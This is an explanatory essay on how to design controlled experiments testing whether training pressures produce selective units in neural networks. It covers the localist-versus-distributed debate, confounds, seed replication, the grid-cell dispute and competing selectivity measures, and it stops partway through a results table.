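# Controlled experiments on whether a training pressure causes selective units in neural networks

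## What is a selective unit, and why might training favour one?

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units arranged in layers. The first layer carries the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the last carries the output, such as a score for each possible label. The units in between are called hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight, or strength, of the connection it came through, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. Training usually starts from small random weights. The network produces an output for each example, and an algorithm (typically backpropagation) calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Every weight then changes slightly to reduce the error, without anyone specifying what each hidden unit should do.

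A selective unit is a hidden unit whose activation separates one item, feature or class from the others, to a degree set by a stated measure. Researchers can find such units by presenting inputs to a trained network one at a time and recording how each hidden unit responds. Many units respond to a mix of inputs with no obvious theme, but some respond to one word, letter, object or class and little else. Why selective units appear is an open question. One kind of explanation is a training pressure, meaning a property of the task, data, architecture or learning rule that makes training more likely to produce them. Some selective units might also appear without any such pressure, or the choice of measure might make ordinary units look selective.

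### Localist and distributed codes

The vocabulary comes from an older argument about how brains and networks represent things. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart contrasted localist representations, in which each entity has its own computing element, with distributed representations, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements and each element helps represent many entities.

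*Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) illustrates the contrast with a computer keyboard and the ASCII code. Each letter on a keyboard has its own key, whereas ASCII represents each character as a string of binary digits, none of which identifies the character by itself. With N units that are either on or off, a localist code can represent N items, while a code that uses every combination can represent 2^N. Ten units can therefore represent 10 items with a localist code and 1,024 with the other. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) describes another drawback of localist codes, which is that when two items have no units in common, what the network learns about one doesn't carry over to the other. This separation is also an advantage, because learning something new about one item doesn't disturb what the network has learned about the rest.

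Whether a code is localist depends on which entities one takes it to represent. Plaut and McClelland illustrate this in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010) with a well-known model of reading that has one layer of units for letters in particular positions and another for whole words. The letter layer is localist with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, since each word activates several letter units and each letter unit responds to many words.

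### Selectivity is not sparsity

Selectivity is how few inputs drive a given unit, while sparsity is how few units respond to a given input. Földiák separates the two by laying out responses in a grid, with stimuli as rows and units as columns. Here is a small example with invented responses, where 1 means that the unit is on.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Share of units on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
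| Stimulus A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Stimulus B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Stimulus C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Stimulus D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Stimulus E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Share of stimuli that drive the unit | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.44 (average) |

Low numbers in the right-hand column mean a sparse pattern, and low numbers in the bottom row mean a selective unit. Unit 1 is as selective as a unit can be here, since only A drives it, yet A has one of the densest patterns in the grid. B has the sparsest pattern, a single active unit, and that unit responds to four of the five stimuli. The two averages have to agree, because both count the same eleven ones among the same 25 cells. As Foldiak and Endres note, they can come apart once activations take graded values. (Some neuroscientists call selectivity "lifetime sparseness", which does not help.)

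So a distributed code can contain a perfectly selective unit. In *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, Martin (2021) uses a larger grid of the same sort to argue that a unit's selectivity doesn't establish whether it matters for the network's answer. Anyone who sees unit 1 switch on can infer that A is present, so the unit is interpretable with respect to the input. But A also switches on units 2 and 3, and which of the three matters for the answer depends on their outgoing weights, which can't be read from the activations.

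Units also differ in what they are selective for, which can be an item, a class or a feature. Martin gives the example of a network that sorts 30 photographs, ten each of cats, dogs and mice. A unit that fires for only one photograph of a cat has high item selectivity. A unit that fires for all ten cats and nothing else has high class selectivity, but only modest item selectivity, because a third of the photographs activate it. A unit that fires whenever a collar is visible, on a cat or a dog, has high feature selectivity, even though "collar" is not one of the classes the network learns. Classes are easy to test exhaustively because each photograph belongs to exactly one and the list is complete, whereas features overlap and nobody can list them all. A training pressure could plausibly raise one kind of selectivity while lowering another, so a claim that some condition "increases selectivity"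 means little unless it specifies which kind.

### The superposition catastrophe

The best-known argument that a network might need selective units starts from an example Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, published in 1961. Von der Malsburg retells it in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*. In the example, a visual system has only four units. One responds to triangles and another to squares, wherever they appear in view. The third responds to any object in the upper half of the visual field, and the fourth to any object in the lower half.

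Separate units for "square", "triangle", "upper" and "lower" can identify a single object. A square at the top, for example, activates "square" and "upper". But a triangle at the top and a square at the bottom activate all four units, and so do the same shapes with their positions swapped. An output unit that detects a square at the top by checking that "square" and "upper" are both active will therefore respond to both scenes. Von der Malsburg called this problem the superposition catastrophe, in which several patterns active at once merge into a blend that no longer shows which items made it.

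The same thing happens in ASCII. The code for A is 1000001 and the code for B is 1000010. Combining them, so that a digit is 1 if it is 1 in either code, gives 1000011, which is the code for C. Földiák calls an item that appears in this way a "ghost" item. According to him, a dense code can represent one item at a time and a sparse code can represent several. A localist code has no limit because each item has its own unit, just as each letter has its own key on a keyboard.

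One solution is to have units for combinations, such as a unit that responds only to a square in the upper field. With two shapes and two positions, this takes four units, the same number as having one unit per feature. But ten shapes, ten colours and ten positions need 1,000 combination units, compared with 30 feature units, and von der Malsburg argues that the number of combinations will always exceed the number of neurons. He prefers a solution based on timing, in which units fire in step only when they belong to the same object. The standard layered network has no such mechanism, and he remarks that training in these networks avoids the problem by creating suitable combination units.

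Rosenblatt's four units are already highly selective, each for its own feature, but the coding of objects as patterns over pairs of units fails. The argument therefore favours units that are selective for whichever things the network must keep apart while several are active, rather than selectivity in general.

"Superposition" has a second meaning in recent work on neural networks. In superposition of features, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. This works well when few of the stored features are active together, because the overlaps then seldom cause problems. It could also explain why many units are unselective, because when there are more features than units, some units have to respond to more than one feature. The superposition catastrophe, by contrast, is a failure that arises when several items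 are active at once, and it can happen even in a layer with more than enough units.

### The candidate pressures

The first candidate pressure is the need to keep several items active at once. *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014), a University of Bristol press release about simulations of short-term memory by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, explains that if one unit codes for RACHEL, another for MONICA and a third for JOEY, switching on all three creates no ambiguity.

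Having few units in a layer could make selective units either less or more likely. A layer with fewer units than classes cannot give each class its own unit, which favours sharing units between classes. But a very small layer also has little room for redundancy, and some researchers have suspected that this forces each unit to take on one clear role.

The structure of the data may also affect whether training favours selective units. A task is systematic if similar inputs require similar outputs, as in mapping spelling to sound, and arbitrary otherwise. Plaut and McClelland expect systematic tasks to produce denser activity, which supports generalisation, and arbitrary tasks to produce sparser activity, which prevents interference.

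Biology adds two considerations, noise and energy. Some redundancy helps when units are unreliable, but not much is needed. Földiák calculates that duplicating a unit that works 99% of the time raises reliability to 99.99%, if failures are independent. Activity in a brain uses energy, so a code with fewer active units uses less. If units are either on or off, having fewer active on average also means that the average unit responds to fewer things.

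Finally, the learning rule alone may produce selective units. Földiák devised one that strengthens connections from inputs to the units they help activate, makes units in the same layer inhibit each other if they tend to fire together, and adjusts thresholds so that each unit fires rarely. This rule leads to a sparse code whatever the task. Networks trained by backpropagation typically have no such inhibition between hidden units.

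### Why the question matters, and a dispute about it

Selective units interest psychologists and neuroscientists because they might help explain the brain. Some recorded neurons are highly selective, including one in a human patient that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to the other people, objects or scenes shown. If an artificial network develops similar units under one training condition but not another, that condition is a candidate explanation for why such neurons exist.

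Selective units would make it easier to study how artificial networks work internally. If each hidden unit stood for one thing, researchers could label the units and then work out the computation from the connections between them. When units respond to several unrelated things, researchers need another way to break the network into parts. Researchers who knew which conditions produce selective units could tell when labelling units might work, and perhaps how to train networks that suit this method.

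Bowers holds the strongest view of what selective units are. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he defends the hypothesis that single neurons code for familiar categories (well-known people, objects, words). The name "grandmother cell" comes from the idea of a neuron devoted to one's grandmother. On this view, such a neuron may respond weakly to similar things, and recognition occurs when its activity passes a threshold. Bowers has argued that selective units in trained networks support this hypothesis and count against the assumption that such networks learn only distributed codes.

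Plaut and McClelland reject this criticism of parallel distributed processing, the tradition McClelland helped to found. They deny that it was ever committed to dense codes made of uninterpretable units. They argue that a network learns its code rather than having one specified by the modeller, and that the network's mechanisms, the learning procedure and the structure of the task determine how dense or selective that code is. On this account, a highly selective unit falls within the range of distributed codes and is consistent with the theory.

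Plaut and McClelland also doubt that "one thing" has a clear meaning. Bowers presumably recognised his toast one February morning, but he had never seen that slice before, so he could not already have had a unit for it. A unit for toast in general would miss distinctions that sometimes matter. If he had a unit for every past slice, recognising a new one would draw on many units together, which Plaut and McClelland do not count as localist. They raise a similar problem about a tulip on McClelland's dining table. Bowers replied that the theory requires a unit for that tulip only if McClelland can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and the look of the particular flower may come from the set of neurons active across the whole visual system.

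This seems a fair answer to the worry about running out of neurons. It also leaves the finer distinctions to a distributed pattern, so the remaining disagreement is about whether knowledge of tulips in general depends on the tulip unit. Recordings of activity cannot settle that. Plaut and McClelland point out that even in a model built with one unit per word, the input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue", so a localist unit can look like a member of a distributed code. The word units are localist in the stronger sense because removing the unit for "time" leaves a model in which "time" is no longer a word. Calling a unit localist is therefore a claim about what the network depends on, which a high selectivity score does not establish.

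The two sides disagree less about the role of training than the tone of their exchange suggests, since both expect a task's demands to shape the code. They differ over which demand produces selectivity. Bowers proposes the need to keep several things active at once, while Plaut and McClelland point to tasks in which similar inputs require different outputs.

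## What must an experiment show before a pressure counts as the cause?

To show that a training pressure causes selective units, an experimenter has to train many networks that differ in one factor. If a network that recalls lists of words has selective units, it might also have developed them while learning single words, or had them before training began. To test whether keeping several items active at once is the cause, the experimenter would train some networks on lists of one word, others on lists of two, three and so on, with the same vocabulary, architecture, learning rule and amount of training. Each condition needs several seeds, which are separate training runs with different random starting weights and data order. If selectivity differs more between conditions than between seeds within a condition, the cause is either the factor or something that changed along with it.

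### What changes along with the factor

The second possibility, that something else changed along with the pressure, is hard to exclude. Suppose an experiment tests whether having more classes makes units more selective by comparing 10 classes with 100 in a network whose last hidden layer has 200 units. The output layer needs one unit per class, so the connections into it increase from 2,000 to 20,000. The task also gets harder, since a random guess is right 1% of the time rather than 10%. With 500 images per class, the training set grows from 5,000 images to 50,000, so one pass through it takes ten times as many weight updates. Keeping the set at 5,000 images avoids this but leaves only 50 images per class.

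The number of selective units expected by chance also changes with the number of classes. Suppose a unit's activations put the test images in a random order, and call the unit selective if all the images of some class rank above all the other images. This is equivalent to a positive B-sel score, which is the lowest activation among a class's members minus the highest among non-members. With two test images per class, the probability of this falls from 1 in 19 for 10 classes to 1 in 199 for 100 classes. If the experimenter instead keeps the total at 200 test images, so that 10 classes have 20 images each and 100 classes have two each, the probability rises from practically zero to 1 in 199. Real units don't order images at random, because images of the same class tend to look alike, so the experimenter has to measure the true base rate.

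A cleverer design trains both groups of networks on the same images. One group learns 100 narrow labels and the other learns 10 broad ones, each covering ten of the narrow classes. But the broad classes contain more varied images, which probably makes it harder for a single unit to respond to every image in a class. I don't think any version of this experiment removes every side effect, so the experimenter has to decide which ones count as part of the claimed cause. If more classes raise selectivity only because the networks train for longer, the result is still useful to someone who wants to build networks with selective units, but it would count against a theory in which classes compete for units.

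### When to stop training

The amount of training deserves separate treatment because every experiment has to choose a stopping rule, and each rule biases the comparison.

If every network gets the same number of weight updates, the networks with the harder task stop at an earlier stage of learning. The harder task will then seem to suppress selective units if they form late, or to promote them if they form early and then fade.

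Comparing networks at equal loss means training each one until its error reaches the same value. The usual error measure for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right label. A network that spreads its probability evenly starts at 2.3 with 10 classes and at 4.6 with 100. When both reach 1.0, both give the right label a probability of about 0.37, but the 100-class network has had to learn more. It has probably also made more updates, so anything that acts gradually during training, such as a penalty on large weights, has had longer to act. Networks with equal loss can also have learned different things. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on why AI research should study training rather than only finished models, cites evidence that smooth loss curves hide abrupt gains in particular skills.

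Comparing networks at equal accuracy has these problems too. In addition, accuracy stops at 100% while the weights can keep changing, so two networks with perfect accuracy may be at quite different stages of training. Researchers who match networks on either loss or accuracy may also be tempted to drop the runs that never reach the target. If a third of the networks fail on the hard task and none fail on the easy one, dropping the failures means comparing all the easy-task networks with only the hard-task networks that succeeded.

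The best remedy is to measure selectivity at many points during training and compare the conditions under all three rules. A difference that holds under all three is unlikely to come from unequal training. A difference that reverses from one rule to another may still be real, but it would concern when selective units appear rather than how many a pressure produces.

### Several levels and several factors

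Testing a factor at only two levels can reveal a difference but shows little about how the effect changes across levels. With lists of one, two, four and eight words, selectivity might rise steadily, jump once the list exceeds one word, or rise and then fall. If the superposition catastrophe is responsible, selectivity should start to rise as soon as two words have to be active together. A dose-response curve, which plots the effect at each level of the factor, can test this. A steady rise isn't proof, because a confound such as difficulty may also rise with list length. A factor with a large effect over a wide range of levels may show little effect over a narrow one.

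A factorial design combines every level of each factor with every level of the others. One such experiment could test both Bowers's candidate pressure (co-active items) and Plaut and McClelland's (arbitrary tasks). The invented results below give the percentage of hidden units that are selective.

| | One item at a time | Several items at once | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic task | 2 | 4 | 2 |
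| Arbitrary task | 3 | 20 | 17 |

Holding several items has an effect of 2 percentage points on the systematic task and 17 on the arbitrary one. The 15-point difference is the interaction. The average effect, 9.5 points, doesn't describe either task. Even in a clean experiment, someone who tested co-active items only on a systematic task would conclude that they barely matter, and someone who tested arbitrary tasks only one item at a time would conclude that arbitrariness barely matters.

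The number of training runs in a factorial design grows quickly as factors are added. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a sweep over ten levels each of three factors: how fast a unit's activity leaks away, how noisy it is, and how much sensory input the experimenters hide. That makes 1,000 combinations, each trained with one seed for 200,000 weight updates. Every level of a factor occurs in 100 networks, which is plenty for estimating its average effect. But if a single combination gives a surprising result, one seed isn't enough to tell whether the combination or the seed is responsible.

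### Why the seed is the independent observation

A layer of 200 units gives 200 selectivity scores, but they aren't independent observations. Units in one network share the data order and the error signal, and a unit that already detects RACHEL leaves less error for the others to remove. Treating dependent observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in a further 36%.

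The size of the problem depends on the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variance in selectivity that lies between networks rather than between units of the same network. The design effect is the factor by which clustering reduces the effective number of observations:

design effect = 1 + (units per network − 1) × intraclass correlation

Suppose there are 5 networks of 200 units each and the intraclass correlation is only 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so the 1,000 units carry about as much information as 91 independent units. Measuring 2,000 units per network would raise this effective number only to about 99, and it can't exceed 100 however many units are measured. Doubling the number of networks to 10, with 200 units each, would raise it to about 183.

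Even 91 overstates the evidence, because the experimenter applies the training condition to whole networks. A comparison of two conditions with five networks each therefore has a sample size of ten. The simplest sound analysis averages the scores within each network and compares the ten averages. A multilevel model, which estimates the variation between networks and between units separately, also works. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* describes such corrections as crucial for avoiding false positives. Animal researchers face the same problem when they treat a parent and measure its offspring. *What is the optimum design for my animal experiment?* cites a survey of such studies in which only 22% had genuine replication and 50% had pseudo-replication.

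Recent work on language models suggests that experiments should account for variation between random seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing training recipes without running any recipe twice. When the researchers changed only the seed, the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that error bars usually reflect. They treat such repeats as the control condition because they show how much results would vary if an intervention had no effect.

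Runs with the same seed can still give different results. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests methods for telling whether an intervention on a network works through the intended mechanism. Rerunning one configuration with the same code on a different graphics processor changed several detection scores by up to 0.21, which is a large change on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

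Some findings about the inside of a network also depend on the seed. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a large set of rarely active features. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), often fewer than half of these features stay the same when researchers retrain the autoencoder from another seed, although frequent and clear features tend to be stable. For selective units, this is a reason to compare how many units reach a given score rather than check whether the same units reappear. Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging over seeds treats seed-specific details as noise. That seems right for a claim about a training pressure, which should hold for whatever network the training produces.

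Results can vary with the input data and the analysis settings as well as with the seed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuits, the small sub-networks that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. They kept the networks fixed, resampled the input data 100 times for each analysis and repeated the search for a circuit. They also varied the search settings. Small changes gave very different circuits, and the estimated causal effect of a single connection varied widely from input to input. An experiment on selective units therefore needs enough test inputs as well as enough seeds, particularly if it claims that the units matter for the output.

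Repeating the training of a large language model is usually impractical. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that most models have no versions trained from other seeds, and names Pythia and OLMo 2 as two families that do. Small networks with a few hundred hidden units take little compute to retrain, so using only one seed is harder to justify in experiments on them.

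### A case in which unstated choices decided the outcome

The clearest warning comes from research on grid cells, neurons in the brain's entorhinal cortex. A grid cell fires when an animal is at any of many locations that form a regular triangular lattice. The causal claim about grid cells has the same form as the claim about selective units, although grid cells aren't selective for one item or class. The proposed pressure is path integration, or tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues state that recurrent networks (networks whose hidden units feed back into one another from one moment to the next) develop grid cells when they are trained to path-integrate and their activations can't be negative.

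In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often networks trained to path-integrate develop grid-like units. Each network received a simulated animal's starting position and velocities in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to output the animal's current position. They trained over 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, activation function, optimiser, loss, starting weights, regularisation, seed and form of the output. A network counted as path-integrating if its error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one hidden unit scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of hexagonal symmetry. Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few had grid-like units.

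The form of the output determined whether grid cells appeared. These networks often have to produce the activity of many output units, each with a preferred location, and the researcher chooses how that activity falls off with distance from the location. Networks trained to output plain coordinates did not develop grid cells, and neither did networks trained on a Gaussian curve, a simple bump around the preferred location. Grid cells did appear with a difference of softmaxes, a narrow bump minus a wider one, with each bump normalised across all the output units. Several earlier papers had described their curve as a difference of Gaussians with equal amplitudes, but their code used the difference of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the curve the papers described, no grid cells appeared.

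They then searched densely among differences of Gaussians, within the range where the theory of Sorscher and colleagues predicts lattices. One run out of 1,086 scored higher than the difference-of-softmaxes networks. Two other runs used the same settings with different seeds, and both scored poorly. A researcher who had tried only the successful seed would have had a positive result.

I wouldn't rely much on the finding that "few" of the 11,000 networks had grid-like units, because that share depends on which settings the sweep included. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had already worked, which they say favours the original claim. The comparison between output curves is much stronger evidence, because the networks were path-integrating with every curve.

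Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grid cells emerge robustly when their theory predicts them and fail to emerge when it doesn't. The theory predicts lattices when the output curves make the pattern of similarity between output activities at different locations strongest at a suitable spatial frequency. A bump with a suppressed surround can do this, but a plain bump generally can't. So they partly agree with their critics, since both sides hold that path integration alone is not enough to produce grid cells.

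In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) noted that the reply had shown grids to be robust to the width of the output curve only from 11 to 13 cm, whereas they had found grids to be fragile in a sweep from 8 to 20 cm. The only difference they could find in the published settings was the number of hidden units, 4,096 in the reply and 1,024 in their sweep. They reran the sweep with 4,096 units and found the same fragility. They also examined new code from the other group that produced square lattices from Gaussian curves. It used a different architecture and randomly switched off half of the relevant units during training (dropout). Reducing the dropout, or changing the learning rate or the optimiser, removed the lattices but left path integration as accurate as before.

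Two controls make the negative results in this exchange more convincing. The baseline was smoothed random noise, which can score well on hexagonal symmetry by chance. Networks trained on the most favourable difference of softmaxes served as a positive control and showed that the procedure could find grid-like units. Without a positive control, a failure to replicate is much weaker evidence, since the new code might be unable to detect the effect.

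Path integration doesn't seem to be necessary either. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports grid-like units in a network without memory that navigated by vision. The units were hexagonal only when training combined a low learning rate with a strict limit on the size of each gradient, the signal that sets how the weights change. Schaeffer and colleagues add that Sorscher's group had itself obtained grid-like units from networks that received no velocity signal.

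Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in their review *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, consider the need for fine-tuned settings "clearly not fatal", since the brain could simply use those settings. They regard the output curve as the more serious problem, because the curves that produce grids fit real neurons less well than plain Gaussians do. They still see a role for path integration. Training with the favourable curves but without path integration produces lattices in two orientations 30 degrees apart, which real grid cells don't have, and adding path integration aligns them. The two factors therefore interact. The output curve largely determines whether lattices appear in these networks, and path integration affects how they are arranged, so "path integration produces grid cells" was too simple a summary of what the experiments had varied.

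### Rival explanations and the controls that test them

Similar alternatives apply to experiments on selective units. The last row of the table is a special case because a pressure can cause selective units that the network never uses. So even if removing the units doesn't reduce the network's performance, the pressure may still have produced them.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that favours the rival |
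|---|---|---|
| Chance: among many units, a few look selective by luck | Shuffle the labels among the test inputs and measure again; repeat each condition over several seeds | Shuffled labels give as many selective units, or conditions differ no more than seeds do |
| Initial weights: the random starting weights already separate the classes | Untrained control: measure the same network before training | The untrained network has as many selective units |
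| Choice of axes: the layer separates the classes along most directions, including those of single units | Random-rotation control: measure selectivity along random axes | Random axes score as high as the units |
| Measure: the formula or threshold makes ordinary units look selective | Apply several measures, and test each on artificial activations with known selectivity | The effect appears under one measure only, or in artificial data without selective units |
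| Unequal training: one condition is further along in learning | Compare the conditions at equal steps, equal loss and equal accuracy | The difference disappears or reverses under another stopping rule |
| Unused by-product: training leaves selective units that do no work | Ablation: remove the selective units, and separately the same number of other units | Removing the selective units does no more damage |

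## How is selectivity measured, and can the measure produce the result?

Whether a training pressure appears to raise selectivity depends partly on the formula used to score each unit's activations. Researchers have used several formulas, which can rank the same units, and even the same training conditions, in opposite orders. Each formula compares a unit's activations on the test items of one class, here called A, with its activations on all the other test items. The unit's score is usually the highest it gets for any class.

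### Four measures

B-sel, from the work of Bowers and colleagues on short-term memory, is positive when some threshold separates every member of A from every non-member:

B-sel = lowest activation in A − highest activation outside A

Bowers and colleagues called units above 0.5 localist in 2014, but in later papers they also considered cut-offs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4.

The class selectivity index compares averages instead of extremes. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) adapted it from neuroscience:

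index = (mean activation for A − mean for the rest) / (mean for A + mean for the rest)

If activations can't be negative, the index for A, the class with the highest mean activation, runs from 0, when every class has the same mean, to 1, when only A activates the unit. At 0.5, the mean for A is three times the mean for the rest, and at 0.9 it is 19 times. A unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low index, so the 2018 paper repeated its analyses with mutual information, which does capture that information.

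Precision is the share of a unit's most activating items that belong to A. In 2015 Zhou and colleagues took the 60 images that activated each unit most and asked people what the images had in common. The researchers called the unit an "object detector" if more than 75% of the images showed the same object. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses a variant that gives more weight to images with higher activations.

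Max-info (maximum informedness), which Martin proposed for this purpose in his thesis, tries every possible threshold and keeps the best result:

max-info = highest value, over all thresholds, of (hit rate + specificity − 1)

The hit rate is the share of items in A above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other items below it. A unit that doesn't separate A from the other items at all scores 0, and one that separates them perfectly scores 1.

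### One unit, four scores

Suppose there are 10 classes of four test items each. A unit has activations of 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the items in class A. Its activation is 0.9 for one of the other 36 items and 0 for the rest.

The mean for A is 0.25 and the mean for the rest is 0.9/36 = 0.025, so the index is (0.25 − 0.025) / (0.25 + 0.025) = 0.82. B-sel is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. For precision, Martin counts as many top items as the class has members, or only the active items if fewer are active. Here two items are active and one belongs to A, so precision is 0.5. The best threshold for max-info lies between 0.9 and 1, where the hit rate is 1/4 and specificity is 1, so the score is 0.25.

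The table compares this unit with three others. The middle two are small versions of artificial examples from *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020), which calls the index CCMAS.

| Unit | Index | B-sel | Precision | Max-info |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit above | 0.82 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One item of A gives 1, everything else 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
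| All of A gives 0.9, everything else 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| All of A gives 1, everything else 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The index can't distinguish a unit that responds to one image from a unit that responds to a whole class and nothing else. It also gives a very low score to the third unit, which separates A perfectly but by a small margin.

A unit can have a high index for more than one class. In the worked example, the class that contains the 0.9 item has an index of 0.78. Gale and colleagues found a unit in a real network that scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw". Only 14% of the images that activated it most were of orangutans, and neither maypoles nor chainsaws were more common.

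### Jitterplots, and units that are selective by being off

A jitterplot is a scatter plot of one unit's activations, and it shows their distribution, which a single score does not. Each point is a test item. Its horizontal position gives the activation, and its vertical position is arbitrary, to keep the points from overlapping. If the members of A are in a different colour, a unit with a positive B-sel shows two clouds of points with a gap between them. The worked example would show a pile of points at zero and two stray points on the right.

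A unit can also separate a class A from the others by having a low activation for A and a high one for everything else. B-sel is then the lowest activation outside A minus the highest activation inside it. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) attributes such "selectively off" units to the lack of an energy penalty for activation in artificial networks. In a brain, where firing uses energy, selective neurons usually fire for the things they select.

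Scoring only "on" selectivity misses units that respond to every class except one. With 10 equal classes, a unit that outputs 0 for class A and 1 for the other nine has an index of only 0.06 for each of those nine. Martin found one such unit, with an off score of 1.0 on B-sel, in a network that sorted pictures of clothing.

But including off units makes the index much less reliable. Any class that never activates a unit has an index of −1 for that unit, which becomes a perfect off score once the sign is dropped. Many units are inactive for several classes. When Martin allowed off scores, 80% of units counted as off under the index, and its mean rose from 0.77 to 0.87. The means of the other three measures rose by only 0.01 or 0.02.

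### The supposed object detectors

Gale and colleagues applied these measures to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that learned 1,000 classes from the ImageNet collection of photographs. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through it, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers. No unit was localist, meaning that none responded more strongly to every image of one class than to any image outside that class.

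The index and precision gave a very different impression. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 recorded units had an index above 0.9, and 14 had a precision above 0.9. One of those 14, which responded most to Monarch butterflies, had a precision of 0.97 and an index of 0.9. Yet only 8% of Monarch images activated it more than every non-Monarch image did, the highest such figure in the network.

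Another Monarch unit had a precision of 0.98 because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were Monarchs. But the test set held 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 images has a hit rate of 5%. The other Monarchs were spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 of them didn't activate the unit at all. The unit's max-info was 0.82, at a much lower threshold.

The unit with the highest max-info, 0.91, also responded to Monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above its best threshold were not Monarchs. Their counts imply at most about 98%, but the larger problem is that this percentage depends on how rare Monarchs were, and only about one image in 580 was a Monarch. A unit that responded to every Monarch and to just 1% of the other images would have a max-info of 0.99, yet about 85% of the images above its threshold would still be false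 alarms. The usual false-alarm rate, the share of non-Monarchs above the threshold, can't have been much more than 9% for the real unit. So nobody could identify a Monarch from this unit alone, but it separates Monarchs from most other images quite well. The low hit rates at strict thresholds are better evidence against calling these units detectors.

The measures were also only weakly correlated across AlexNet's units. The correlation was 0.38 between precision and the index, 0.15 between max-info and precision, and 0.14 between max-info and the index. One unit had an index of 0.94, the highest in any hidden layer, but only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most came from the same class.

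To see whether newer networks differed, Gale and colleagues examined units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had labelled bus detectors using Network Dissection. This method compares the area of an image where a unit is active with the area that a concept occupies, and the unit counts as a detector if the overlap is more than 4% of the combined area. Gale and colleagues tested the units on 100,000 ImageNet images, of which 300 were buses. The top unit in VGG-16 responded to 99% of the buses but also to 64% of the other images, and no unit had more than 58 buses among its 100 most activating images. This comparison is a little unfair to Network Dissection, because a photograph with another label can still have a bus in it. But the overlap criterion is so lenient that being labelled a detector is little evidence of a unit's selectivity for whole images.

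They also tested activation maximisation, a popular method that needs no photographs. It generates artificial images that activate a unit as strongly as possible, and researchers then name what they see in them. Volunteers judged sets of such images for 3,299 AlexNet units. In the two hidden layers tested, fewer than 5% of units had images in which at least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object, compared with 59% in the output layer. Even when the volunteers agreed on an object for a hidden unit, it seldom matched the class with the highest index.

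These results make it hard to compare papers on what produces selective units. The recurrent networks in which Bowers and colleagues reported localist units differ from the image networks with high-index units in task, architecture and size, and the researchers also measured selectivity differently.

### Floors and ceilings

Martin's thesis compares the four measures on small networks, where their differences are easier to trace. He trained 108 networks on three tasks: identifying species of iris from four measurements, recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), and recognising items of clothing (Fashion). He varied the size, depth and activation function, with three seeds per combination. After he excluded networks that failed to learn at least one class, 78 networks remained, with 9,547 units in total.

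Martin sets negative B-sel scores to zero, and 70% of units scored zero even though their activations differed a great deal. The other three measures have a maximum of 1.0, which very different units can reach. One unit responded to a single digit image out of thousands and scored 1.0 on both the index and precision, but only 0.0009 on max-info. In total, 11% of units had zero activation for at least 99% of the items. Max-info scores such sparse units sensibly, but it gives 1.0 to every unit that separates a class, whether the gap is 0.001 or 0.9. Martin considers max-info the most reliable of the four measures and suggests adding B-sel to it to distinguish between the best units.

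The number of "selective" units therefore depends heavily on the criterion:

| Task | Networks kept | Units | Precision above 0.75 | B-sel above 0 | B-sel above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 36 of 36 | 4,194 | 4,048 (97%) | 2,800 (67%) | 99 (2%) |
| MNIST | 28 of 36 | 3,529 | 1,403 (40%) | 6 (under 1%) | 0 |
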